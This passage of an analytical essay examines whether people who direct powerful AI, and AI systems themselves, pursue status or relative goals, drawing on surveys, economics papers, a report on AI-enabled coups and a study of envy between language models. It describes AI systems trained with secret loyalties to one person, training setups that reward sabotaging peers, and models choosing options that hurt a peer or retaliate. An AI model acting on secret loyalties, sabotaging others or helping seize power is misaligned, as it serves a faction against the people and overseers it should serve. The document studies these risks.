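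Another possibility is that people wanted the $100 billion to benefit somebody else. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say they would use the money to help people. But they ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did, so it isn't clear how seriously to take their stated plans.

At the time of the survey, $100 billion would have made the winner the richest person in the world, so the top prize would appeal both to people who wanted as much money as possible and to people who only wanted to be first. An AI system would pursue these two goals very differently. The finding that the people who chose this prize valued power fits both goals. A follow-up study could separate them by offering the same prize and adding that another person already has $200 billion. This should make the prize much less appealing to people who only want to be first, but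 not to people who want as much money as possible.

The survey also averaged about 240 people per country, so the figure for any one country could easily be off by five percentage points, and the community samples may not represent their countries. A more serious problem is that almost none of the participants had ever had $10 million. They were predicting what they would want in a very different life, and people who get that much may find that they want more.

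### Whether wants grow with what people have

The economist Richard Easterlin thought wants grow in this way. He and his colleagues used an American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten desirable goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a holiday home, a second car, travel and nice clothes. In Easterlin's analysis, people wanted about two more of the goods than they had, and this gap stayed the same while their incomes rose.

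Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people. They object that earlier analyses used narrow subsets of it and sometimes used education in place of reported income. In the full data, about a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer of them on average.

Bain says that journal reviewers rejected this work partly because ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. He replies that nobody raised this objection to Easterlin's work. His complaint about a double standard is fair, but the objection is still a good one. A family that owns all ten goods has no unfulfilled wants on the list, even if it now wants a yacht, so richer people would appear more satisfied whether or not they were. The survey's broader questions are more useful because they don't have this limit. Only about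 half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. That proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which suggests that the desire for wealth depends partly on circumstances.

Psychologists have found some support for Easterlin's side. In *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (2020), Cameron Anderson, Angus Hildreth and Daron Sharps found that people with high status in their groups wanted status more than people with low status did. The same was true when the researchers assigned status at random, so the difference can't be entirely due to ambitious people rising to the top. High-status people wanted more status partly because they were more confident that they could get it or keep it. Wang, Jetten and Steffens also found in *The More You Have, the More You Want?* (2020) that people of higher social class desired wealth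 and status more.

This seems to contradict Bain and Bongiorno's finding that socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference to the prize people chose. Confidence may explain the discrepancy. People tend not to strongly desire things they think they can't have, and a well-off person can more realistically hope for a fortune. In the lottery, everyone had the same chance at every prize, so confidence didn't affect their choices. If this explanation is right, people's wants may grow when a powerful AI system makes more attainable. But the two kinds of study also measure different things, since a person can want wealth badly and still want only a certain amount of it.

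Happiness researchers have studied whether more money still makes a difference to people who already have a lot. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth published an analysis of about 1.7 million reports that 33,391 employed Americans had made on their phones during the day. Average well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income and showed no sign of levelling off at $75,000 a year, where an influential earlier study had found a plateau in people's day-to-day emotions. Killingsworth later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had co-written the earlier study, and Barbara Mellers to reconcile the two results. In 2023 they reported that well-being levels off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth or so of people but continues to rise for the rest.

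A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so these results are evidence against satiation, at least over the range of incomes that the data cover well. They are weaker evidence about whether people keep wanting more. People may stop trying to earn more even though it would make them slightly happier, because the extra work would mean giving up something they value more. People who earn more than others also have a higher rank. If Luttmer is right that richer neighbours make people less happy, part of the rise in happiness with income comes from being ahead of others, and that part would disappear if everyone's income rose together.

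### Evidence on the very rich

Very few studies include people rich enough to test whether the richest people stop wanting more. For *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (1985), Ed Diener, Jeff Horwitz and Robert Emmons wrote to people on the *Forbes* list of the wealthiest Americans and compared the 49 replies with those of 62 people from the same areas. The rich were somewhat happier on average. But we can't know whether the people who replied were like those who didn't, and the study didn't measure how much more the respondents wanted.

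For a 2018 paper, Grant Donnelly and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires. Those with more than about $8 million or $10 million were only modestly happier than those with less, and people who had earned their wealth were happier than people who had inherited it. Michael Norton, one of the researchers, told *The Atlantic* that when he asked wealthy people how much more they would need to be perfectly happy, nearly everyone said two or three times as much, however much they already had.

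If that is typical, the very rich have a finite target at any given time, but the target rises as their wealth does. Someone with $10 million who wants three times as much will aim for $30 million, and on reaching it will aim for $90 million. Such a goal has no stopping point, even though it involves no comparison with anyone else. But people who have just said that they are not perfectly happy may name a multiple because it is an easy answer. They were also asked what they would need to be perfectly happy, not what they were trying to get.

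In 2024 Killingsworth found that the wealthy people in these earlier studies were considerably more satisfied with life than people in his own American sample who earned more than $500,000 a year. The size of the difference is uncertain because the groups answered different surveys decades apart. This research includes few, if any, people with tens of billions of dollars, the group that matters most here. There are few of them, they seldom answer questionnaires, and what they say publicly about money may have more to do with their reputations than with what they want.

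What they do with their money is easier to observe but hard to interpret. A founder who keeps $50 billion in company shares may want to be richer or to keep control of the company. A founder who gives most of it away may feel they have enough, or may be competing for admiration.

### Who comes to direct powerful AI

None of these studies set out to sample people who run AI companies or governments. People don't get those positions through anything like random selection, so the typical respondent is not a good guide to those who hold them.

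If one person in five has unlimited wants, even a group of ten people chosen at random has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. That person can affect the rest, because rivals who would gladly have stopped acquiring more may have to keep up.

Competition for the top positions could raise the proportion further. In the simplest contest, where each unit spent has the same cost, rivals spend in proportion to how much they value winning. Someone who values winning four times as much as a rival spends four times as much and wins 80% of the time. Suppose a career is a series of such contests between randomly paired people, in which only the winners go on, and the one in five people with unlimited wants value winning four times as much as everyone else. They would make up 30% of the winners of the first round, 42% of the second, 57% of the third and 71% of the fourth.

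Nobody has measured whether four is the right number, and real careers also depend on talent, luck and family. People reach the top of an AI company by different routes, and some were researchers who showed little interest in money. Boards and voters sometimes reject candidates who are too obviously greedy.

Bain and Bongiorno's survey also provides some evidence against strong selection. If people with unlimited wants regularly beat everybody else, they should be better off on average, but socioeconomic status had no meaningful link with the choice of prize. A link could exist without showing up in the survey, because the people who chose the maximum tended to be young and may not have had time to get ahead. Most of the effect in the example also comes from repeated rounds of competition, so it would be largest among people at the very top, and a community survey includes hardly any of them.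 The finding is still a reason to doubt that wanting more money is enough to get it in ordinary life.

Selection probably matters less for the desire for status than for the wish for unlimited money. Anderson and Hildreth found that the students' competitive attitude to status did not depend on narcissism, sex, age or socioeconomic status. If nearly everyone wants to be respected more than others, the people at the top will too, however they got there, though competition could still favour those who want it most. Only a minority want unlimited money, and they tend to value power, which someone directing a powerful AI system would have.

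Staněk and colleagues found so few spiteful people that even strong selection would leave them in a minority. Starting from 1.7%, and with the same advantage in every contest, they would be about one in ten after four rounds. But even a few spiteful people could lead others to destroy much more if everyone knew that they existed and nobody knew who they were, because nearly half of the students would destroy a partner's money if they expected the partner to destroy theirs.

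## Would abundance satisfy the people who direct powerful AI?

In most of the countries that Bain and Bongiorno surveyed, a majority of participants chose a prize of $10 million or less for their ideal life. The world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion, or about $60,000 per person. If AI systems and robots made the world a thousand times richer, an equal share would be about $60 million. Some writers on AI therefore hope that abundance will remove most of the reasons to fight over resources, even for the few people who direct the most powerful systems.

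### Drexler's argument

The engineer Eric Drexler makes this case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A "Paretotopian" outcome is one in which almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off. The argument has four premises:

1. AI could increase total resources enormously, and the people in charge understand this before they decide whether to cooperate.
2. The more resources someone has, the less they value each additional unit.
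3. Trying to take a much larger share could start a conflict that destroys the gains.
4. Each side can defend itself even if the other has more, so neither needs to seize resources for its own safety.

If all four are true, each side does better by accepting a reasonable share of the new wealth than by fighting for most of it.

Suppose A and B start with 0.5 units of resources each, and the total then grows from 1 to 1,000. If A has logarithmic utility, taking half of the new total raises it by ln(500/0.5), or 6.9, while taking 90% raises it by ln(900/0.5), or 7.5. So by settling for half, A still gets 92% of the utility gain from taking 90%.

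But 90% is worth 0.6 more than half whether the total is 1 or 1,000. Moving from half to 90% multiplies A's holdings by 1.8 in both cases, and the gain on a logarithmic scale depends only on that ratio. Drexler admits this in a footnote. He thinks most people would be much more eager to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although the formula gives both steps equal value. He may well be right, but then the argument depends on wants that level off faster than a logarithm.

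The risk of conflict gives the argument a firmer basis. Suppose A would get 90% by fighting, unless the fight destroyed the growth and left both sides where they started. The table shows the highest risk of that outcome A would accept.

| Total after growth | Value of half to A | Value of 90% to A | Largest risk A would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 20% |
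| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 4% |

A becomes more careful as there is more to lose. This is also why Drexler insists that decision-makers see the whole expansion in advance and treat it as a single choice. Seventeen steps of 50% each compound to nearly a thousandfold increase, but an actor who looked only one step ahead would accept a 59% risk at the first step.

If fighting only changes who gets what and can't endanger growth, abundance doesn't affect whether an actor with logarithmic utility should fight. Suppose the alternative to fighting is an equal split, and a fight would leave the winner with 90% and the loser with 10%. The actor should fight only if its chance of winning is above 73%, whether the total is 1 or 1,000.

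Now suppose A values only the logarithm of the *ratio* between its holdings and B's. Growth that they share equally adds nothing, because the ratio stays at 1. If A moves from half of the total to 90%, the ratio rises to 9 and A gains 2.2 in value, however large the total is. If the fight destroys the growth but leaves the two sides equal, A loses nothing it cares about, so it would accept almost any risk of that outcome.

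Drexler concedes that concern for relative status can limit the effect of abundance, but replies that very unequal wealth could still coexist with a high standard of living for everyone. That outcome would suit people who end up with less, and a leader who only wants to keep an existing ratio of wealth. But it gives a leader who wants a higher ratio no reason to stop acquiring resources. Drexler says the desire for power over others "remains problematic" and connects it to security. He believes that each side could defend itself despite unequal resources, but leaves most of the case for this to further work. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain, and it is also the one a frightened government would care about most.

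### How abundance can make a fight more tempting

Most people presumably want some comfort and some standing. Suppose A's utility is −1/*x*, where *x* is its own holdings, plus 0.1 times the logarithm of the ratio. The first term levels off quickly as *x* grows. If A fights, it again ends up with either 90% or 10%.

| | Total of 1 | Total of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from winning 90% instead of accepting half | 1.11 | 0.22 |
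| Loss from ending up with 10% instead of half | 8.22 | 0.23 |
| Chance of winning that makes a fight worthwhile | 88% | 51% |

Abundance removes four fifths of what A could gain by winning, as optimists hope, but it also removes almost all of what A could lose, because even the loser has 100 units and can live very well. A rich actor would therefore fight on slightly better than even odds, while a poor one would fight only if it were nearly sure to win. Abundance also intensified the contest between two equals, where rivals who had run out of other good uses for their money spent 98% of it on trying to win.

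The danger of losing the abundance would still restrain A. Even if A were otherwise certain to win, it would accept no more than about a 10% risk that the fight left both sides with 0.5. So abundance is a good reason not to start a nuclear war, but a much weaker reason not to take control quietly, by a method that transfers resources and destroys very little.

### Goals that grow with resources

People also have wants that don't level off and have nothing to do with standing, such as wanting to help others. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, begins its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) with a hopeful argument. People soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but there are always more people to help, so those who become extremely rich should eventually give most of their money away.

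For example, suppose someone gets ln(*c*) utility from spending *c* on themselves and 0.001 utility from each unit they give to a cause. They spend their first 1,000 units on themselves, because until then spending another unit on themselves adds more than 0.001. If their wealth grows from 1,000 to a million, the share they give rises from nothing to 99.9%, although they care no more about the cause than before.

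Forethought accepts that most resources would go toward the desires with the slowest diminishing returns, but doubts that these would usually be desires to help others. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake, or build endless shrines to themselves. Others might want to spread an ideology, or to own more enormous works of art than a rival does.

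Today's richest people aren't especially generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. The essay rightly treats this as only weak evidence, because billionaires don't spend most of the other 94% on themselves either. Much of it stays invested, and annual giving doesn't show whether the owners plan to give everything away at death.

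The table compares how much A gains from having 90% instead of 50% under five kinds of goal. Each row has its own utility scale, so only the changes from left to right within a row are meaningful.

| What A values | Total of 1 | Total of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants that level off, −1/*x* | 0.89 | 0.0009 |
| The logarithm of its holdings | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| The logarithm of the ratio to B's holdings | 2.2 | 2.2 |
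| Its share of the total | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Its holdings themselves, *x* | 0.4 | 400 |

Abundance almost removes the reason to be greedy for someone who wants a comfortable life, but increases it a thousandfold for someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible or fill as many planets as possible with believers. The latter would accept a 44% risk of losing the growth for a chance to get 90% of it, while someone with logarithmic utility would accept an 8% risk.

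Devotion to a cause may drive more acquisition than the desire for status does. A principal who wants to be first can stop once the lead is secure enough that more resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them. But if a cause can use every unit of resources equally well, and each unit is worth more to the cause than what it takes to get it, an AI system working for that cause has no reason to stop, even after every rival has given up. A cause may also weaken a principal's scruples, since people sometimes do things for a cause that they would be ashamed to do out of vanity.

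On the other hand, people who want resources for a cause can often make bargains that wouldn't help people competing for status. If two people share a cause, neither minds which of them holds the resources. If their causes differ, they may still value different things. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. No such division would satisfy two people who each want to own the most galaxies, because only one of them can.

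### Inequality when machines can do all the work

The gap between the richest people and everyone else also depends on how wealth grows once machines replace workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without more workers to hold them, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. But if robots can do all the work, each new machine stays useful however many there are, and nearly all income eventually goes to the machines' owners.

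Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for incomes in the United States before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Under full automation, they expect income inequality to settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saves the same fraction of their income and earns the same return. If the richest save a larger fraction or earn a higher return, inequality keeps rising.

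Suppose A and B have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and A reinvests 90% of the income while B reinvests half. After fifty years, B has done very well in absolute terms, since B is 117 times as rich as at the start and has spent generously all along. But B has fallen far behind in relative terms, because A is now about 33 times as rich as B.

Trammell and Patel make the same distinction in their advice. Readers who care about their place in the future distribution, and not just their budget, should start accumulating early and, if they reach the top, "save almost everything". Those far behind should take unusually large risks, as a runner-up with a rank goal would, because they have no other way to catch up, even though they will probably lose everything. Recklessness is a mistake at the top, because in the long run almost all wealth goes to people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule,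 which maximises the average logarithm of wealth. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, the rule is to stake a fifth of one's wealth each time, whereas someone who stakes everything each time will almost certainly end up with nothing.

Unlike Frank's job candidates, who competed by spending too much on suits, the owners of an automated economy would compete by saving too much. Their savings wouldn't be wasted like spending on a contest, because the machines they bought would still exist afterward. But an AI system managing such a fortune would never reach a point where it should stop reinvesting, because a rival who kept saving would overtake the owner.

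These predictions depend on many assumptions. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht complains that the debate conflates how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much returns differ and who really pays a tax. Other critics think the most doubtful assumption in Trammell and Patel's essay is that humans will still own the capital. Property rights depend on someone able and willing to enforce them, and people might have little say in that if AI systems ran the economy and the armed forces. A commenter on the essay predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AI systems understand better than human investors do. If AI systems could own property and reinvested all their income, they would also outgrow human owners, as A outgrew B.

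Some critics also ask why anyone should mind the inequality. Someone with a good home and plenty of money may not care that another person owns the Andromeda galaxy. Luttmer found that people with richer neighbours were less happy, but this finding may not apply to someone as remote as the owner of a galaxy. A better reason to worry about the inequality is that very rich people can turn wealth into power over everybody else.

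### Who would want a galaxy

When Patel shared the essay he wrote with Trammell, he predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would be "controlling all the galaxies". Many readers found this absurd. It is hard to think of anything a person could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one, and a claim to a distant galaxy is worth little unless machines there obey the owner.

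The sceptics are probably right about houses, food and travel, but a few selfish wants could use far more resources. If people could live for as long as their energy supply lasted, someone with twice the energy could live twice as long. Money might also buy more intelligence or better health, and people may never feel they have enough of those. Beyond these wants, a second galaxy would mostly be useful to collectors, people with a boundless cause and people who want to own more than others.

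The blogger Scott Alexander discusses a more ordinary version of this ambition in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay from early 2026. A popular idea in Silicon Valley was that people had only a few years left to get rich before AI fixed everyone's position for good, leaving the rest in a "permanent underclass". Alexander observes that this idea mostly troubled people who were already well off and feared that only future oligarchs would have good lives. He argues that if humanity survives and a few oligarchs do take over, there will be so much wealth that even the unlucky will be fine. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokes that the worst case is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

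The joke separates fear of poverty from desire for status. People who work frantically because they fear poverty should relax if they can count on getting a moon. If they still worry because other people will have bigger moons, they want status. As Alexander describes it, the worry seems to be mainly about security, though calling the feared outcome an "underclass" suggests that rank matters too. He is relying on his impression of the people around him, so we can't tell from it how common either motive is.

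People who are promised a moon also depend on someone to give it to them. The donor could be only slightly generous, since 0.1% of a total that has grown a thousandfold equals everything that exists now. But a donor who pledges that share might not give it, and can do so only while they still have the resources and are free to give them away.

A company or government that says it must lead in AI may be motivated by profit rather than by fear of rivals or love of being first. A company that wants profit would give up the lead if second place paid better. In practice nobody offers it that choice, so outsiders have to judge from smaller ones, such as whether it turns down profitable partnerships that would leave it in second place.

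### What AI lets a principal do without

Very rich people already have more money than they can spend on themselves, but money doesn't remove every limit on what they can do. Their time and attention are limited, and skilled people are hard to identify and may not want to work for them. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had Jeff Bezos's fortune behind it, yet SpaceX far surpassed it.

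AI workers could loosen all of these limits. Once one copy of an AI system can do a job well, its owner can run as many more as the available computers allow, without having to persuade any of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies, each working day and night. The estimate assumes that the systems match human experts and use no more computation than a human brain.

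A principal's desire to be richest could also keep driving acquisition after the principal's death, even if no heir shared it. Great fortunes have usually shrunk because some heir eventually spent the money. Trammell and Patel expect owners to look for better ways to control what their heirs do with it, and an AI system could follow a principal's saving plan for centuries.

The most dangerous limit to remove is the need for other people's consent. Even dictators, Forethought points out, rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler has to leave these people something worth having, which restricts how far above everyone else the ruler can rise. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove the restriction:

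- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone inside an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve the public while working for one person. Those systems could then pass the same loyalty on to the next generation they help to build.
- A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, to hack or to design weapons.

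The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and stop it. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that they all go along is about 0.004%. If the coup needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people who see others obeying are more likely to obey, so the true difference is smaller. But ordinary coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, and a force of that size could be one of the first that a military automates.

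If one copy of an AI model would help with a coup, the others probably would too, because copies don't make decisions independently as people do. If the developer has successfully trained the model to refuse, none of the copies will help. So control over how a model behaves could matter more than control over any number of soldiers. An executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty today would need help from the engineers who train it, and they could refuse or go to the authorities. Forethought worries about what happens once AI systems have replaced those engineers.

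The report recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for secret loyalties, giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Each measure makes a would-be ruler depend on other people's cooperation again. The main weakness is that a powerful leader could try to abolish these measures before seizing power. Forethought replies that a leader acting alone can't remove some of them, and that many leaders never think about seizing power until they see a clear opportunity.

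Wide access is also dangerous. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that other companies' models, and eventually freely available ones, will gain similar hacking abilities, which could let a smaller group disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. But wide access also gives defenders these abilities and prevents any single leader from having exclusive use of them.

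Abundance might make coups less appealing, since people who already have nearly everything they want have little reason to risk prison. Norway is an encouraging example because it became very rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it is only one country, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needed its workers and soldiers. Leaders who suspect each other would still have a reason to act first, however comfortable they are, if each believes the other may soon be able to seize everything. People who want power for its own sake would, for the first time, be able to use AI to get it without sharing it.

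### Status needs an audience

An AI workforce can't simply produce admiration, and a ruler who forces a crowd to applaud knows that the applause doesn't show respect. Somebody who wants real respect therefore has a reason to keep other people alive, free to form their own opinions, and well enough off to care about more than survival. This makes the desire for status less dangerous than the desire for power, which a ruler can satisfy just as well while being hated.

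Alexander appeals to the desire for status to weaken the desire to be richer than others. If humanity spreads across the galaxies, he argues, a huge number of future historians will study the few people who lived when AI arrived. He points out that St Veronica is still famous for giving Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem. By the same logic, people who did something kind or interesting in these years would be remembered longer than those who ended up with a moon 20% bigger than everybody else's. This might persuade readers who want respect, because there are many ways to earn a place in history, but it doesn't address fear or the desire to give orders.

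The need for an audience is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. A founder who compares himself with five other founders can get all the respect he wants from those five, so his desire for status gives him little reason to care what happens to anyone else. Persuasive AI systems could also win him admiration he hasn't earned. Some people may come to enjoy praise from AI companions as much as praise from people.

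### Status and the demand for human work

The desire for status could help ordinary people keep their jobs. If machines could make almost anything cheaply, owning what they make would no longer impress anyone. Human time would still be scarce, because each person has only 24 hours a day. People who want to stand out would then look for things that take up other people's time, such as handmade furniture, live performances or a human cook. Some shops already embroider customers' initials on factory-made shirts, presumably because a handmade look still carries prestige.

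Even a slight preference for human work could greatly raise workers' pay in a very rich economy. Suppose total income grows a thousandfold and people spend only 1% of it on human labour. Workers would then earn ten times the entire income of today's economy. Since they now receive roughly 60% to 80% of income, their total pay would rise at least twelvefold. But some things they wanted, such as land in a popular city, would also cost far more.

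Demand for human-made goods challenges the prediction that nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel accept that some jobs may be "intrinsically human", but reply that full automation, in the sense that matters for their argument, doesn't require every job to disappear. Consumers only have to find machine-made goods a good enough substitute that their spending doesn't shift rapidly to human-made ones as machine-made goods become plentiful. The disagreement is therefore about consumers' tastes, and today's luxury markets can't settle it, because few people have yet had to choose between a human and a machine that does everything as well.

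Status-seekers could also compete for scarce things that create no jobs. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. The more the rich spend competing over beaches, old paintings and planets, the less of their money reaches workers. Counterfeits are another problem, because a machine that can copy a handmade chair exactly, including its small flaws, will undermine the market for handmade chairs unless buyers can check who made them.

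Workers who depended on this demand would also have much less power than workers do now. Today a strike can stop trains, hospitals and factories, and soldiers can refuse to fire. A strike by cooks and portrait painters would inconvenience the owners of an automated economy, but their factories would keep running and their armies would still obey them.

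## Could AI systems themselves come to hold relative goals?

So far, people have wanted to be ahead, and AI systems have only worked for them. A system might also come to care about its own standing, for instance by wanting to outdo other models. It holds a relative goal in this sense if, in many settings and without being asked, it gives up other things it wants in order to do better than others. One spiteful move is not enough to show this, because the system can be playing a part or following an instruction.

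### How a system could acquire a relative goal

AI systems might acquire relative goals by imitating people. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and much of that text is about people who boast, envy and compete. A model that can continue a story about an ambitious courtier can also act like an ambitious courtier in a context that prompts such behavior.

A system can also acquire a relative goal more directly, when a principal tells it to beat a rival. It then pursues that goal for as long as the instruction stands. The goal might outlast the instruction if a developer trained the model on many tasks that all reward beating someone. The model could then learn to try to win whenever it notices a competitor, even on jobs where its principal doesn't want it to.

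Training by competition can give an AI system relative goals without any instruction to pursue them. When a Go program learns by playing against copies of itself, it gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by more. This is a rank goal, but it applies only to the game. A general-purpose model trained against other agents in markets, debates and games might learn a broader relative goal, especially if weakening its opponents was often the easiest way to win.

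In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces human status-seeking to what he calls Approval Reward. He thinks the brain has an innate reward signal that makes people feel good when someone paying attention to them seems pleased, and bad when that person seems displeased. The signal also operates when people only imagine what their friends or heroes would think. In his account, it leads people to seek status and credit, and to take pride in following social norms when nobody is watching.

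Byrnes argues that ordinary rewards would not have this effect on a machine. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would come to want someone to notice it following the rules, and would be willing to deceive people to get it. Human Approval Reward is different because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans, which other people can't see. He therefore expects systems that learn mainly from rewards to have no such drive unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models show some of it because they imitate people who have it, though he is undecided about how deep this goes. He doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence, but companies already use them as agents, so what they pick up by imitation already matters.

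If Byrnes is right, an AI system that doesn't care about status is not necessarily safer. He expects it to pursue its other goals ruthlessly, because it would also lack the wish for approval that restrains most people. Approval doesn't have to be relative, since a teacher can be pleased with a whole class. But it becomes competitive when it is scarce, as when a human rater has to choose the better of two models' answers.

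### Why comparing answers in training is not enough

Some training methods sound more competitive than they are. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward. If the rewards have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, an answer with reward *r* gets an "advantage" of

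(*r* − *m*)/*s*.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if four answers get rewards of 10, 6, 6 and 2, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four rewards had been 100 points higher, the advantages would be the same.

All four answers come from the same model, which writes each one without seeing the others and can't lower their rewards, so this isn't a status contest even though the advantages always add up to zero. An answer can get a higher advantage only by getting a higher reward, and if the reward is for correct arithmetic, that means doing the arithmetic correctly. Subtracting the other three answers' rewards reduces noise without changing which habits training strengthens on average, because those rewards don't depend on what the model wrote in this answer. Including the answer's own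 reward in the mean only shrinks the average update, to three quarters of its size when there are four answers. Dividing by *s* mainly changes how much each question counts.

The argument fails if the members of a group can affect one another's rewards. Suppose four copies of a model run shops in the same simulated town, each copy's reward is its own profit, and the trainer compares each copy's reward with the group's average. One copy spends 10 on a trick that costs each of the others 20. Its own profit falls by 10, but the average falls by 17.5, so it gains 7.5 relative to the average. Training would then strengthen sabotage, although the reward depends only on the copy's own profit. The trainer could avoid this by comparing each copy with copies running shops in other towns, where the trick has no effect, so the sabotage would count as a loss of 10.

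### An experiment on envy between models

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) tested whether eight existing models care about relative results, using a game and a set of questionnaires. In the game, a model chooses among four options, each of which gives points to the model and to a peer. In the first turn, it sees only the options. In the second, the researchers tell it that it is ahead or behind, by a small or a large margin, and let it change its choice. In the third, they tell it the peer's choice, which they have scripted, and let it change again. The 56 pairings of models, four messages about the score and four possible peer moves produced 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables.

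Here is one of the three payoff tables, with the scores that follow from the researchers' formulas.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | "Self-first" | "Gap-focus" | "Peer-reduce" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model whose only goal is to maximize its own points chooses A. A model whose goal is to maximize the pair's combined points also chooses A, which gives 12 in total, while B gives only 5. A model whose goal is to be ahead, but which also values its own points, chooses B, which gives it one point fewer than A and its peer six fewer. A model with a gap goal chooses D. With the mixed goal *x* − γ*y*, where *x* is the model's points and *y* is its peer's, the best choice is A if γ is below 1/6, B between 1/6 and 2/3,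 C between 2/3 and 3/4, and D above 3/4.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues found large differences between models. In this table, Llama-4-Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that hurt its peer badly, even when this lost it points. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B stayed cooperative and talked about fairness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B whatever the researchers told them, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to the peer's moves. Grok-3-mini mostly tried to gain points for itself.

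The study's measures of these differences have problems. The "self-first" score is zero when a model takes the most points for itself and 1 when it takes the fewest, so it measures points given up. When the researchers report that self-interest rose from one payoff table to another, models sacrificed more under their formula. In the table above, as printed, a model's lead grows as its own points fall, but the researchers describe the lead as growing with its own points, so that selfish and competitive motives agree. All three scores rise together from A to D, so high scores don't show whether a model wanted a bigger lead or wanted to hurt its peer.

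The label "cooperative" is doubtful too. In another payoff table, A gives the model 5 points and the peer 7, B gives 4 and 2, C gives 1 and −1, and D gives −3 and −5. The researchers say that Mistral reliably chose B there and had the lowest envy scores. Claude and DeepSeek chose B every time, which gave them the highest possible score for gap-focus, and the researchers suspect that their "ethical framing can mask competitive positioning". If Mistral chose B as reliably as they did, its scores should have been the same. The distinction seems to be based on the reasons the models gave. B is not especially generous either, because A would have given the pair twice as many points.

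GPT-5-mini explained that it preferred B to A in this table because A would leave it "worse off comparatively". The researchers list this under non-envious reasoning and treat it as harmless, but it may be the most interesting result. A model that turns down a fifth point because its peer would get seven is acting on a relative preference, if a mild one. Under the mixed goal, it chose as if its γ were above 0.2.

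Some choices that look envious may have other explanations. After an aggressive move by its peer, Qwen-3-30B switched from A to C and gave up four points. B would have given it the same lead and three more points than C, so a wish to be ahead can't explain the switch. It looks more like retaliation, as with the students in Brno who burned a partner's money only if the partner burned theirs. DeepSeek justified one hostile choice by wrongly saying that a score of −3 for itself and −4 for its peer put the peer one point ahead.

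The framing also invites competition. The researchers present the game as a 100-point evaluation, name a competitor and announce who is ahead. A model could reasonably conclude that somebody wants it to win, and it would then be following an implied instruction. The researchers could check this by running the same table with an instruction that only the model's own points matter, and again with the peer's points going to nobody. If a model still gave up points after being told that only its own matter, that would be much better evidence of a relative goal.

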